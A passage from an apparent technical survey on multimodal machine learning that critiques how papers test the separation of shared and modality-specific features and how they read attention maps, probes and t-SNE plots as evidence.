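The methods differed more in leakage. Texture is a shared feature, so it should not be in the private text vector. At 64 dimensions, however, texture could be predicted from that vector with over 90 per cent accuracy for every method except FAnchor, for which accuracy was at most 46 per cent.

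That is much better, but guessing would give 10 per cent. Identifying one of ten equally common textures takes 3.3 bits of information, and Fano's inequality gives the minimum needed for a classifier to reach a given error rate. An accuracy of 90 per cent requires at least 2.5 bits, and 46 per cent requires at least 0.6. The true amounts could be higher, since the vector may hold information that a linear probe cannot read.

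Leakage generally rose with vector length for all methods. Vo and colleagues suggest that spare capacity lets a representation store content beyond what it is meant to hold. Colour has ten values and fits easily into a few dimensions, which leaves the others with no assigned content. Training encourages the model to fill them, because a reconstruction loss falls whenever the private vector stores another detail of the input, and a contrastive loss falls whenever it stores something else that distinguishes one example from another. That detail can be the texture, since the penalty against storing it is weak or absent. Some of the rise may also come from the probe, since a linear classifier can read several attributes more easily from 64 numbers than from 4.

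Leakage can come from vectors that are too short as well as too long. When all three attributes were shared, FAnchor's private text vector leaked texture at low dimensions. The shared vector was too short to capture texture fully, so the reconstruction loss pushed the remainder into the private one. The leak shrank as the shared vector improved.

In the same experiment, modality-specific information also leaked into the shared vectors. In a version where the images lacked colour and the captions lacked shape, only texture was shared. With 16 or more dimensions, every method, including FAnchor, encoded the colour in the text's shared vector. FAnchor's identifiability theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes continuous factors and a shared vector with exactly as many dimensions as there are shared factors.

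The choice of contrastive loss also affects the separation. In a version where shape was specific to the images, Vo and colleagues changed only FAnchor's contrastive loss. At 64 dimensions, a probe read the shape from the image's shared vector with 90.6 per cent accuracy after training with InfoNCE and 43.7 per cent after training with AnchorNCE. This fits the earlier point that InfoNCE doesn't strictly rule out modality-specific content.

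### VGGSounder: real clips and overlapping labels

Real recordings don't come with attributes that a researcher can remove, so the test depends on human labels. VGGSounder is a set of video clips labeled with 309 classes of sound. Annotators marked each label as audible, visible or both. Labels that are only audible make up an audio-specific task, labels that are only visible make up a video-specific task, and labels that are both make up a shared task. Vo and colleagues trained one probe on each representation to predict the classes and scored its top prediction separately on each task. They used F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true labels that the predictions cover.

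They ran each method with several settings and plotted the private vectors' scores on their own tasks against their scores on the shared task. The points for all methods lay along a diagonal, so better scores on the specific tasks came with more leakage of shared information. FAnchor generally leaked less. At similar leakage, its audio-private vector did slightly better on the audio task than those of DisentangledSSL and a variant of DisentangledSSL that trains both steps together. RePercENT had the highest scores on the specific tasks but also leaked more. Changing a method's settings can move it along the diagonal, so comparing two methods at a single setting each can be misleading.

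Vo and colleagues left FactorCL out of the plot because its vectors preserved too little information. Its audio-private, video-private and shared vectors scored 11.4, 18.4 and 38.7 per cent on their own tasks, compared with at least 14.9, 23.1 and 48.0 per cent for the other methods. With so little information in its vectors, FactorCL's leakage would have looked small even if it had separated shared and private features poorly.

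The labels are one cause of the diagonal. In one clip of a storm, the annotators marked "wind noise" as audible but not visible, and "wind rustling leaves" as visible but not audible. Under these labels, the two are unrelated pieces of specific information. But the moving leaves are a visible sign of the wind heard in the audio, so each modality carries information about the other's label. A video vector that records the moving leaves also reveals that there is probably wind. No method could therefore score perfectly on both requirements for this clip, and the leakage a probe measures here is partly a property of the scene.

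The same clip has the shared label "raining" and the audio-only label "thunder". Vo and colleagues looked up the five clips whose FAnchor vectors were closest to this clip's. In the audio-private space, all five had the label "raining", although rain is supposed to be shared content. In the shared space, three had the label "thunder", which is supposed to be audio-specific. Rain and thunder often occur together, so a vector that encodes one also predicts the other.

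The overlap also helps explain how changing λ moves FAnchor along the diagonal. A high λ makes the shared vectors drop some shared content, and the reconstruction loss then makes the private vectors store it. On Clevr-4, where the attributes are independent, this is leakage. On VGGSounder, the extra shared content also improves the score on the specific task, because the specific labels partly depend on it. A higher specific score therefore does not necessarily mean that the specific representation is better.

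### Reconstruction gain

Reconstruction gain, a measure that Wang and colleagues introduced, needs no labels. One trains decoders to rebuild the original input from the shared vector alone, from the specific vector alone and from both. Each decoder's score is R², the fraction of the input's variance that it recovers. If both vectors hold the same content, having both is no better than having one. If they hold different content, having both helps. Rizou and colleagues compute the gain as

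RG = R²(both) − ½ [R²(shared) + R²(specific)].

For the speaker's face, which consists of s and a, the following arrangements are possible:

| Shared vector | Specific vector | R² shared | R² specific | R² both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| s | (s, a) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (s, a) | (s, a) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| constant | (s, a) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

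Reconstruction gain correctly falls when the vectors repeat each other, as in the second and third rows. But it is as high as for a correct separation when the contents are swapped, or when the shared vector is empty and the specific vector holds everything. It therefore measures whether the two vectors are complementary, but can't show whether the content is in the right one.

On the first of two drug datasets, Wang and colleagues reported a gain of 0.591 for cell images with DisentangledSSL, compared with 0.524 to 0.547 for three other methods. DisentangledSSL also had the highest gain on the second dataset and for the molecules. But when Rizou and colleagues tested it on MOSEI, its gain for text was 0.015, the lowest of four methods, while RePercENT's was 0.076. The two papers used different data and different decoders (small neural networks in the first, linear ones in the second), so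 the ranking of methods by this measure doesn't carry over between settings.

Rizou and colleagues add two checks that involve the other modality. First, they compare the two modalities' shared vectors using CKA, a rescaled version of HSIC that is high when the same clips lie close together in both spaces. This check would catch the swapped arrangement, because the face's a and the voice's s are unrelated. Second, they try to reconstruct one modality from the other's specific vector, which should be impossible. On MOSEI, R² was between −0.021 and −0.001 for all four methods, slightly worse than always predicting the average, and the researchers conclude that no method leaks. Supporting that conclusion requires showing that the same linear decoder succeeds with the shared vector. Otherwise, its failure with the specific vector may only mean that the task is too hard for it.

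High agreement between the shared vectors does not imply that they preserve information either. On MOSI, RePercENT had a CKA of 0.72 and DisentangledSSL 0.02, yet a probe predicted sentiment less accurately from RePercENT's shared vectors (60.0 per cent) than from DisentangledSSL's (64.5 per cent). This may be because the probe received the shared vectors of both modalities, so it could have used sentiment information that only the text's shared vector contained.

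### Which part predicts the label

Many papers instead report how well each part predicts the labels of an ordinary dataset. In the MultiBench results of Wang and colleagues given earlier, the shared vector was useful for predicting sentiment in MOSI, while the specific vector did little better than guessing. For sarcasm in MUSTARD, the specific vector was the more useful one. Their explanation is that sarcasm depends on cues that belong to one modality, such as a sardonic expression.

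These results show where a linear probe can find the label, but they can't reveal leakage, because nobody knows beforehand whether sentiment in these clips is shared or specific. A specific vector that scores at chance on sentiment may be free of leakage, or it may hold no information at all.

The pattern is also not robust. When Rizou and colleagues retrained DisentangledSSL on MOSI and probed the text-specific and video-specific vectors separately, the text-specific vector reached 65.4 per cent and the shared one 64.5, with standard deviations above one point. The same method on the same dataset thus led to different conclusions about whether only shared content predicts sentiment. The choice of β affected the MOSI result, and it matters for MUSTARD too. In the original experiments, raising β from 1 to 100 raised the shared vector's accuracy on MUSTARD from 54.1 to 57.3 per cent, with a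 standard deviation of 3.1.

### Why t-SNE plots are weak evidence

Papers often show a picture alongside these measurements or instead of them. t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, plots each high-dimensional vector as a point on a flat map and is designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. In a typical figure, with points coloured by modality, the faces and voices form separate clouds before training, and their shared vectors overlap afterwards. This overlap is presented as proof that the model has learned shared features.

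An overlap shows that the two sets of vectors have similar distributions, which a similarity loss such as MISA's directly optimizes. It does not show that the vectors preserve shared information or exclude modality-specific information. If both encoders output random noise from the same distribution, the clouds overlap perfectly but contain nothing about the speaker. Modality-specific information can also remain when the clouds overlap. Suppose the face's shared vector is (s, a) and the voice's is (s, b), where s is common to both modalities and a and b are each specific to one. If both vectors take the same four values equally often, the clouds coincide, although half of each vector's content is modality-specific.

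Separate clouds of shared vectors from different modalities do not prove failure, since the modality gap can keep vectors apart even when they carry the same information. Figures in which the shared and specific vectors form separate clusters do not prove that the features were separated, because adding a constant to one set of vectors would produce such clusters even if both sets held identical content.

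t-SNE adds distortions of its own. It preserves neighbourhoods and not distances, so the space between two clusters on the map and the size of each cluster can be meaningless. The picture also changes with the random starting point and with the perplexity, a setting for roughly how many neighbours each point has.

A more informative figure would connect each clip's face and voice with a line, making random pairing visible. A better test, which doesn't need the map, is to count how often a face's nearest voice is its own, in the original space and on new clips, and compare that rate with the rate for shuffled pairs. A higher rate for the true pairs would show that the vectors share something about the individual clip. Vectors like (s, a) and (s, b) could still pass this test, so detecting the smile in the shared vector requires a probe trained to predict it.

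## How attention maps are read as evidence for shared or specific features

Papers that separate shared from specific features often print an attention map of the fusion step next to the t-SNE plot. Researchers commonly draw one of four conclusions from such maps:

- The weights over the shared vectors of different modalities are about equal, so the modalities are aligned.
- The specific vectors receive substantial weight, so they are useful.
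- A word gives a high weight to a certain video frame, so the two have a meaning in common.
- One modality receives most of the attention, so the model relies on it most.

The conclusions about alignment and common meaning are about what the vectors contain, while those about usefulness and reliance are about what drives the prediction. An attention weight measures neither directly, so a paper's other evidence matters, such as the effect of removing a modality.

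### MISA's attention figure

MISA's fusion step applies self-attention to six vectors per clip, a shared and a specific one each for words, face and voice, so the weights for one clip form a six-by-six table. Hazarika and colleagues average these tables over all test clips and print one average table per dataset. They interpret each column as one input vector's contribution to the attention layer's six output vectors. The figure does not include the weights of the final network, which combines those six outputs.

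Suppose, with invented numbers, that every row of such a table looked like this:

| Shared words | Shared face | Shared voice | Specific words | Specific face | Specific voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The three shared vectors have equal weights, the specific vectors receive 0.70 in total, and the words receive the most. Hazarika and colleagues describe the same pattern, though their weights may be quite different. They conclude from the equal weights that the shared vectors are aligned and that the modality gap has shrunk. They also conclude from the weight on the specific vectors that both kinds of vector provide information in the fusion.

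Aligned modalities should receive equal weights, because the layer computes all six keys with the same matrices. If a clip's three shared vectors were identical, their keys would be too, and they would receive the same weight from every query. But equal average weights don't show that the modalities are aligned. The face could receive 0.20 in half of the clips and nothing in the rest, the voice could do the opposite, and both columns would still average 0.10. Comparing the model with one trained without the similarity loss would help, because if that model's weights were just as even, alignment could not be the explanation.

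In *Explicit Representation Alignment for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that separately trained text and image encoders produce mismatched spaces, and that the fusion model then learns to rely mainly on the text. They instead describe the image in words so that a single language encoder can process both. If they are right, uneven attention to the modalities could be a symptom of misalignment, but it could also occur because the text is more informative.

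### The same paper's ablations

Hazarika and colleagues also trained versions of MISA with parts missing. Two versions learn both shared and specific vectors but fuse only one kind, and another never learns specific vectors. The correlation in the table is between predicted and human sentiment scores.

| Version | MOSI error | MOSI correlation | MOSEI error | MOSEI correlation | UR_FUNNY accuracy (%) |
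|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.555 | 0.756 | 70.6 |
| Fuses shared vectors only | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.555 | 0.750 | 69.8 |
| Fuses specific vectors only | 0.858 | 0.716 | 0.563 | 0.752 | 70.1 |
| Learns shared vectors only | 0.811 | 0.737 | 0.561 | 0.743 | 68.8 |
| No words | 1.450 | 0.041 | 0.801 | 0.090 | 55.5 |
| No face | 0.798 | 0.756 | 0.558 | 0.753 | 69.7 |
| No voice | 0.849 | 0.732 | 0.562 | 0.753 | 70.2 |

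In the figure, the language vectors have the largest attention weights. The ablations are consistent with this, since removing the words drops the correlation almost to zero on both sentiment datasets. Hazarika and colleagues suggest two reasons unrelated to fusion: the transcripts are manual and therefore clean, and BERT was pretrained while the face and voice encoders were trained from scratch.

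The claim that the specific vectors contribute fits the results better on MOSI than on MOSEI. Leaving them out of the fusion raises the error on MOSI from 0.783 to 0.850. On MOSEI, it does not change the error and lowers the correlation only from 0.756 to 0.750. Hazarika and colleagues make no exception for MOSEI when they describe the contribution of the specific vectors. Leaving out the shared vectors instead raises the error on MOSEI by 0.008, so either kind of vector is nearly enough by itself on that dataset.

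The MOSI results don't fully support the paper's claim that fusing only one kind of vector still improves performance over the simpler variants. Fusing only the shared or only the specific vectors beats the baseline without any separation on MOSEI and UR_FUNNY, but on MOSI that baseline has a lower error (0.810) than either version. Learning only shared vectors also gives a lower error on MOSI (0.811) than learning both kinds and fusing only the shared ones (0.850). A likely explanation is that when the model also learns specific vectors, some of the useful content ends up in them, because the reconstruction loss allows it in either kind, and the fusion step never receives it.

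Each row of the table is a separately trained model, so the MOSEI result means that a model trained to predict from shared vectors alone can match the full model. The full model might still rely heavily on its specific vectors, because the shared encoder in the reduced model could have learned to carry the content that the full model keeps in them. The ablation therefore finds that the specific vectors are of almost no use for improving the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the full model uses them. The attention figure is the only evidence for that.

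### Weight on private features in DBR

Papers still often infer a feature's usefulness from its attention weight. *Mitigating Shared-Private Branch Imbalance via Dual-Branch Rebalancing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called DBR with three modules. TSF processes the shared features, AGPR keeps the private features of different modalities distinct while allowing controlled exchange between them, and BRF fuses everything with attention. On the MOSI and MOSEI test sets, the private features receive more attention than the shared ones, especially for language, and the paper concludes that they play "a more critical role".

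Unlike the MISA paper, the DBR paper also shows how the attention map changes when part of the model is removed. Without AGPR, private features receive less attention than shared features, and the error rises from 0.681 to 0.732 on MOSI and from 0.526 to 0.577 on MOSEI. This is reasonable evidence that AGPR makes the private features more informative and that the fusion step gives them more attention as a result. It does not establish that private features matter more than shared ones, because no version of DBR fuses only one kind. The nearest comparison is with removing TSF, the module for shared features, which raises the error by 0.045 on MOSI and 0.034 on MOSEI. Removing AGPR raises it by 0.051 on both.

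As printed, the equations merge each modality's shared and private vectors into a single vector before the attention layer. That layer then has no separate shared and private features to weigh against each other, so it is unclear what the plotted weights refer to.

DBR also learns a weight for each of its three modules, and the paper plots these weights beside an estimate of each module's contribution. The two rank the modules in the same order in all eight columns of the plot. BRF comes first, with an average weight of 0.40 on MOSI and 0.42 on MOSEI, and an average estimated contribution of 0.59 and 0.61. Meng and colleagues write that the ablations fit this pattern. But removing BRF raises the error less than removing either of the other modules:

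| Module removed | MOSI error | MOSI correlation | MOSEI error | MOSEI correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.811 | 0.526 | 0.788 |
| TSF | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.560 | 0.759 |
| AGPR | 0.732 | 0.773 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| BRF | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.749 |

BRF ranks in the middle by correlation. On both measures, removing the module with the largest weight does less harm than removing at least one other module.

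The small differences in MISA's MOSEI column are also weak evidence, because the DBR paper lists MISA's error on MOSEI as 0.594 and the original paper lists it as 0.555.

### Cross-attention as a claim about correspondence

When the queries come from words and the keys from video frames, researchers often interpret a high weight as a match between a word and a frame. *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) made this interpretation influential with a model called MulT. Earlier models needed preprocessing that averaged the video and sound over the duration of each word, so that the word, video and sound sequences had the same length. MulT skips this preprocessing and passes information between the full sequences by cross-attention. It has a stack of cross-attention layers for each of the six directions between modalities, such as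 video to language, where the words supply the queries.

Tsai and colleagues describe conventional alignment as a special case of cross-attention. If each word could attend only to the frames recorded while the speaker was saying it, the attention map would form a staircase along the diagonal. Cross-attention allows weight on any frame, so a frown can influence the representation of a word spoken several seconds earlier.

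As evidence that the model uses this freedom well, the paper shows part of one map from the third layer of the video-to-language stack. It covers about six seconds of a MOSEI clip, or roughly 90 columns at 15 frames per second. Words such as "movie" and "disappointing" have high weights on frames at the start and end of the window, where there are large changes in facial expression. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to connect meaningful signals across the two modalities.

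MulT's attention maps are easier to interpret than most because every layer takes its keys and values from the lightly processed video sequence rather than the previous layer's output. Each column therefore still corresponds to a short stretch of video. The rows are harder to interpret because, after the first layer, each word's vector already contains visual information from earlier layers.

The evidence for correspondence is nevertheless thin: one window from one clip, with the strong facial changes identified by eye. "Movie" is also an odd example of a word that suggests emotion. The paper's ablations support a different claim, that cross-attention improves predictions. On MOSEI without word alignment, the error was 0.653 for a transformer that received only language, 0.648 for one that applied self-attention to all three sequences joined end to end, and 0.591 for MulT. A version of MulT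 with only the cross-attention that passes video and sound to language had an error of 0.605. These gains could also occur if each word collected information from the video that words do not carry.

A model for merging images takes exactly that view of the same operation. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion from Decomposition*, present DeFusion++, which combines several pictures of one scene, such as an infrared and a visible photograph. It extracts common and unique features with two attention formulas that differ only in the source of the keys. With 1 and 2 marking the two images, the formulas for features taken from image 1 are

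- common: softmax(Q₂ K₂ᵀ / √d) V₁
- unique: softmax(Q₂ K₁ᵀ / √d) V₁

In the common case, the model computes the attention weights from image 2 alone and uses them to average the values of image 1. Because the result draws on both images, it is meant to favour neither. In the unique case, the model swaps the roles of queries and keys between the two images, which according to the paper "emphasizes differences rather than commonalities".

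The formula for unique features is the same as MulT's cross-attention when video is the first modality and words are the second. The MulT paper presents this operation as a way to find what two modalities have in common, while the other paper presents it as a way to find what they do not share. The formula alone supports neither reading, because training determines what counts as a match between a query and a key.

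In DeFusion++, the training losses mostly determine which features are common and which are unique. One loss pushes the two versions of the common features, one built from each image's values, to resemble each other. Another requires an image's unique and common features together to reproduce the output of a large network pretrained on images of that type. Constant common features would satisfy the first loss, as with the distance losses described earlier.

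The evidence is stronger for ordinary photographs. The researchers make two damaged copies of one picture by covering different parts with noise, so they know which regions survive in both copies and which in only one, and they train the model to reproduce these regions. The correct separation isn't known for infrared and visible pairs, so the paper shows decoded pictures instead. The unique infrared part contains bright regions that suggest objects, the unique visible part contains texture, and the common part contains the background. Looking at decoded features is a more direct check than looking at weights, but it depends on what the viewer thinks should be unique.

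### A modality's share of attention

Vision-language models process image and text tokens in one sequence, so one can add up the attention that each modality receives. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025), a study of datasets for detecting misinformation, states the usual inference. It measures information flow from the attention matrices and claims that comparing the flow from image and text "intuitively reveals" which modality the model relies on.

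In August 2025, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, turned the comparison into two indices. Let A_T and A_O be the total attention that the generated words give to text tokens and to the other tokens, averaged over heads and over a chosen group of layers, and let n_T and n_O be the numbers of those tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares the average text token with the average token of the other modality:

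MDI = (A_T / n_T) / (A_O / n_O).

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

AEI = [A_T / (A_T + A_O)] / [n_T / (n_T + n_O)].

An MDI or AEI above 1 means text receives more than its proportional share of attention. Suppose 64 text tokens receive 0.7 of the attention and 576 image tokens receive 0.3. Each text token gets about 0.011 on average and each image token about 0.0005, so the MDI is 21. Text makes up a tenth of the tokens, so the AEI is 0.7/0.1 = 7.

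Wu and colleagues computed the indices for models that combine text with images, video, audio, time series or graphs. In the last two layers, the MDI was 15.6 for the image model LLaVA-1.5-7B, 33.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 157.5 for the video model VideoLLaMA3-7B. Only the graph model gave its text tokens less attention than the others, with an MDI of 0.20. (The figures contain at least one discrepancy. For the image model Kimi-VL the main table lists 28.39, while the per-token averages in the appendix give 2.8.)

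Text can have a high MDI while receiving less total attention than the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes about 119 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens per question. In its last two layers, the image tokens together receive 54 per cent of the attention, but text receives 33 times as much attention per token. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that text also receives more attention per token in LLaVA-1.6-7B, while the image receives more total attention in the early layers and text receives more in the deeper ones. Whether attention maps suggest that a model relies on text therefore depends on the measure and the layer, even if attention is accepted as evidence of reliance.

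#### Repeating and removing tokens

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the indices depend on the number of tokens. They kept the text fixed and repeated the audio, time-series or graph tokens 5 or 10 times, which added length but no new content. The table gives the MDI in the last two layers.

| Modality combined with text | Original | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
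| Time series | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| Graph | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

Repetition alone moved the graph model from favouring graph tokens to favouring text. If the split of attention between the modalities had stayed the same, ten copies would have raised the MDI tenfold. It rose only about 5 to 7.5 times, so the repeated modality received a somewhat larger total share of attention, even though the higher MDI implied stronger text dominance.

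In *Diagnosing the Curse*, He, Liao and colleagues raise this as an objection to per-token measures in general. The number of image tokens grows with the square of the resolution, and dividing by this larger number makes text falsely appear extremely dominant. In the example above, doubling the width and height of the image would give 2,304 image tokens. With the same 0.7 and 0.3 split, the MDI would rise from 21 to 84.

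The opposite experiment removes image tokens. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 33.23 per cent correctly with all of its image tokens. With 90 per cent of them removed, it answered 33.70 per cent correctly when a method called FasterVLM chose which tokens to keep, and 30.29 per cent when the choice was random. FasterVLM keeps the tokens with the highest attention weights from a summary token in the vision encoder, so its advantage over random removal is evidence that attention weights can help identify the tokens that matter.

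The MDI does not reflect this difference. It fell from 15.63 to 3.46 with FasterVLM and to 3.49 with random removal, although random removal lowered accuracy by three points. On a second benchmark of 500 questions, accuracy was 73.4 per cent with all tokens and 72.6 per cent after informed removal of 90 per cent of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the image sequence is redundant for these tasks. Low attention per image token may therefore be harmless, since a model can make full use of an image while giving little weight to most of its tokens.

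#### Attention share and reliance on the image

One experiment in the study directly addresses whether a modality's share of attention shows how much the model relies on it. Wu and colleagues sorted the MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by their MDI on LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared accuracy with and without the image. Removing the images raised accuracy from 15 to 20 per cent in the group with the lowest MDI, where image tokens received the most attention relative to text, and lowered it from 30 to 10 per cent in the group with the highest MDI.

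The paper interprets this as a fault in the model, which gives images too little attention on the questions that need them. But a model that loses 20 points without the image was relying on the image, whatever its attention weights were, so the result could also mean that the index is a poor measure of reliance. The result comes from one model and one benchmark, and the accuracies quoted for these groups are all multiples of 5, which suggests that each group had few questions. Wu and colleagues call the indices "not causal measures of modality importance".

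Later work has been less careful with the indices. *Information Router for Mitigating Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2026) uses the MDI and AEI to measure how much a model uses each modality, and takes lower values as a sign that the model relies less on a single one. Its method, MoIR, replaces part of the least informative channels of each modality's tokens with content from the other modality before the language model processes them. The MDI fell in most of the experiments, but accuracy did not change consistently with it. In one comparison on the question set ScienceQA, the MDI fell from 198 to 90 while accuracy fell from 73.7 to 70.5 per cent. In another, on a video benchmark, the MDI rose from 296 to 375 while accuracy rose from 43 to 100 per cent.

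Kim and colleagues also tested reliance on the image more directly, by replacing the images in VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, with random noise and counting how often the model's answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer probably did not depend on the image. For questions that need the image, the rate of unchanged answers was 57.8 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 25.2 per cent with MoIR, while the MDI on the same dataset fell by only 6 to 10 per cent. The rate also fell for questions that can be answered without the image, from 69.3 to 37.0 per cent, so part of the change may be a general sensitivity to noise in the image rather than better use of its content.

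## Why attention weight and effect on the prediction can differ

The experiments with the MDI suggest that a modality's share of attention can be a poor guide to how much a model relies on it. One reason is that a token's effect on the prediction depends not only on its attention weight but also on the length of the vector that the weight multiplies, whether other tokens carry the same content, and whether earlier layers have moved content between tokens.

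### Weights and value vectors

An attention layer outputs the sum Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ, where αⱼ is the weight and vⱼ the value vector of token j. Token j therefore adds αⱼvⱼ. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, and a video frame has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. The word adds a vector of length 0.09 and the frame adds one of length 0.5. On the attention map, the word looks nine times as important as the frame, even though the vector the frame adds is more than five times as long.

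Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting the length of αⱼvⱼ instead of the weight. (Their vⱼ includes the final matrix that the layer applies to each head's output.) They tested this on BERT with 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. The length of the value vectors typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average for a head, so the fiftyfold gap in the example is extreme. For most tokens, plotting the length would mainly change their order relative to tokens with similar weights.

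Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators' value vectors tend to be short where the weights are large, so the separators add little. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Rare words also had longer value vectors than common ones, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length. The correlation between frequency rank and weight was only 0.06, so a map of weights would not show that BERT discounts common words.

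The same paper tested the correction on a task with known answers, which comes closest to checking the claim that cross-attention finds matching items. In a German-to-English translation model, the researchers matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight or the greatest corrected length, then compared these matches with ones made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with corrected lengths, averaged over five training runs. For these figures, the researchers assigned each row of the map to the English word that the model had just read. If each row is instead assigned to the word that the model is about to produce, the error rates rise to 47.7 and 41.4 per cent. Even with the correction, interpreting a cross-attention map depends on which word each row is taken to represent.

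A vector's length also doesn't determine its effect on the prediction. If the classifier uses only the first coordinate of the layer's output, and the frame's value vector points along the second, the word's 0.09 affects the prediction but the frame's 0.5 does not. Two long vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel. A token with a small weight can still have a large effect. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, compare such a token to a pinch of salt, which is a small part of a dish but strongly affects its taste.

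### When the shared vectors are equal

Shared features have a separate problem. Suppose training has worked perfectly, so the shared vectors of a speaker's words, face and voice all equal one vector c. As in MISA, one attention layer processes them along with the modality-specific vectors, and nothing marks which modality a vector came from.

As noted for MISA's figure, three identical shared vectors have identical keys, so each query gives all three the same weight α. The layer also computes all values with one matrix, so the three have the same value v and together add 3αv to the output.

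With α = 0.10, the three add 0.30v. Weights of 0.30, 0 and 0 would add the same amount, as would 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. Only the total affects the output, so any split of that total between the modalities gives the same prediction.

Alignment would thus explain the even weights in a figure like MISA's, but those weights can't show which modality supplied the content. The derivation doesn't depend on what c contains, so the weights would also be even if all three vectors had collapsed to a constant.

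Equal weights don't imply that the vectors are equal either. Suppose the face's shared vector is (s, a) and the voice's is (s, b), where s, a and b stand for agitation, smile and cheerful tone as before. If the key matrix uses only the first entry, the two vectors get equal weights on every clip, even though the second entry of each is specific to its modality. The split matters here because moving weight from face to voice replaces a with b in the output.

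The total weight on shared content also depends on how many modalities carry it. If one shared vector and three modality-specific vectors all have the same score, the shared vector gets 0.25 of the attention. Three copies of the shared vector would together get 3/6, or 0.50, although they contain no more information than the single vector.

The equal vectors are a special case of a more general result. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that when a sequence has more tokens than each value vector in a head has entries, some value vectors are linear combinations of others, and changes to the weights can cancel out. If there are at least two more tokens than entries, infinitely many sets of positive weights that sum to 1 will generally give exactly the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, so this applies to texts of 66 tokens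 or more. For a model with 576 image tokens and heads of 128 entries, the weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions without changing that head's output. MISA has only six tokens, too few for the theorem to apply, but weight can still move between tokens with equal value vectors without changing the output, whatever the sequence length.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect, and they call the rest effective attention. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts grew longer. It also lacked the raw weights' peak on separator tokens in the middle layers. For the three equal vectors, though, effective attention turns weights of 0.30, 0 and 0 into 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Because it always splits the weight evenly among equal vectors, it still does not help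 to tell the modalities apart.

One objection is that a model cannot choose its weights freely, because it computes them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) takes this into account and finds that whether the output determines the weights depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. The objection is correct for three equal shared vectors, since the layer can produce only the even split. But the layer would produce that split whatever the vectors contained, so the split is not evidence about their content.

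### Weights that must sum to 1

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the example from the first section, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave three video frames weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights, although every frame now matches the query badly. The weights in a row always sum to 1, even when the other tokens contain nothing useful for the token being updated.

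A model can put a large attention weight on a token whose value vector is short, which leaves the output almost unchanged. This explains the large weights on separator tokens in BERT. Tokens that receive large weights but carry little content are called attention sinks. In language models, they are often punctuation or the token that marks the start of the text.

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found sinks among the image tokens of large multimodal models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, certain image patches, mostly in the background, received high weights whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup". Their vectors had extremely large values in two particular coordinates. The start-of-text token has extremely large values in the same two coordinates, which depend on the language model LLaVA is built on. The researchers counted a token as a sink if its value in either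 coordinate was at least 20 times the typical size (root mean square) of the vector's entries.

They then blocked attention from text tokens to the sinks, which had little effect on the model's performance, but blocking attention to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it significantly. The sinks' weighted value vectors were also much shorter than those of other image tokens. Someone looking at the original attention map would have judged the sinks to be among the most important parts of the image.

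The weight on a sink can still matter. When Kang and colleagues moved 60 per cent of the sinks' weight onto the other image tokens in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored 0 on three benchmarks. When they did this only in heads that concentrate on image content, scores rose slightly, for example from 31.1 to 33.7 on MM-Vet. A likely explanation is that many heads depend on sinks to keep the weights on other tokens low.

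Sinks distort any measure of a modality's share of attention. Suppose the image receives 0.5 of the attention, but 0.4 goes to two background patches that are sinks. The image looks as important as the text, although the patches with content receive only 0.1. Sinks among the text tokens inflate the text's share in the same way. In a small fusion layer, a modality-specific vector with a high weight could also be a sink, and a reader can't rule this out without knowing the lengths of the value vectors.

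### Context mixing

After the first layer, the vector at a position no longer represents only its original input. Suppose a model has two attention layers and a classifier that reads only the vector of the word "brilliantly". In the first layer, the word gives a weight of 0.8 to a video frame and 0.2 to itself, while the frame attends only to itself. In the second layer, the word gives 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to the frame. If each layer replaced each vector with the weighted average of the vectors it attends to, the frame's share of the word's final vector would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, even though a map of the second layer suggests that the prediction comes from the text.

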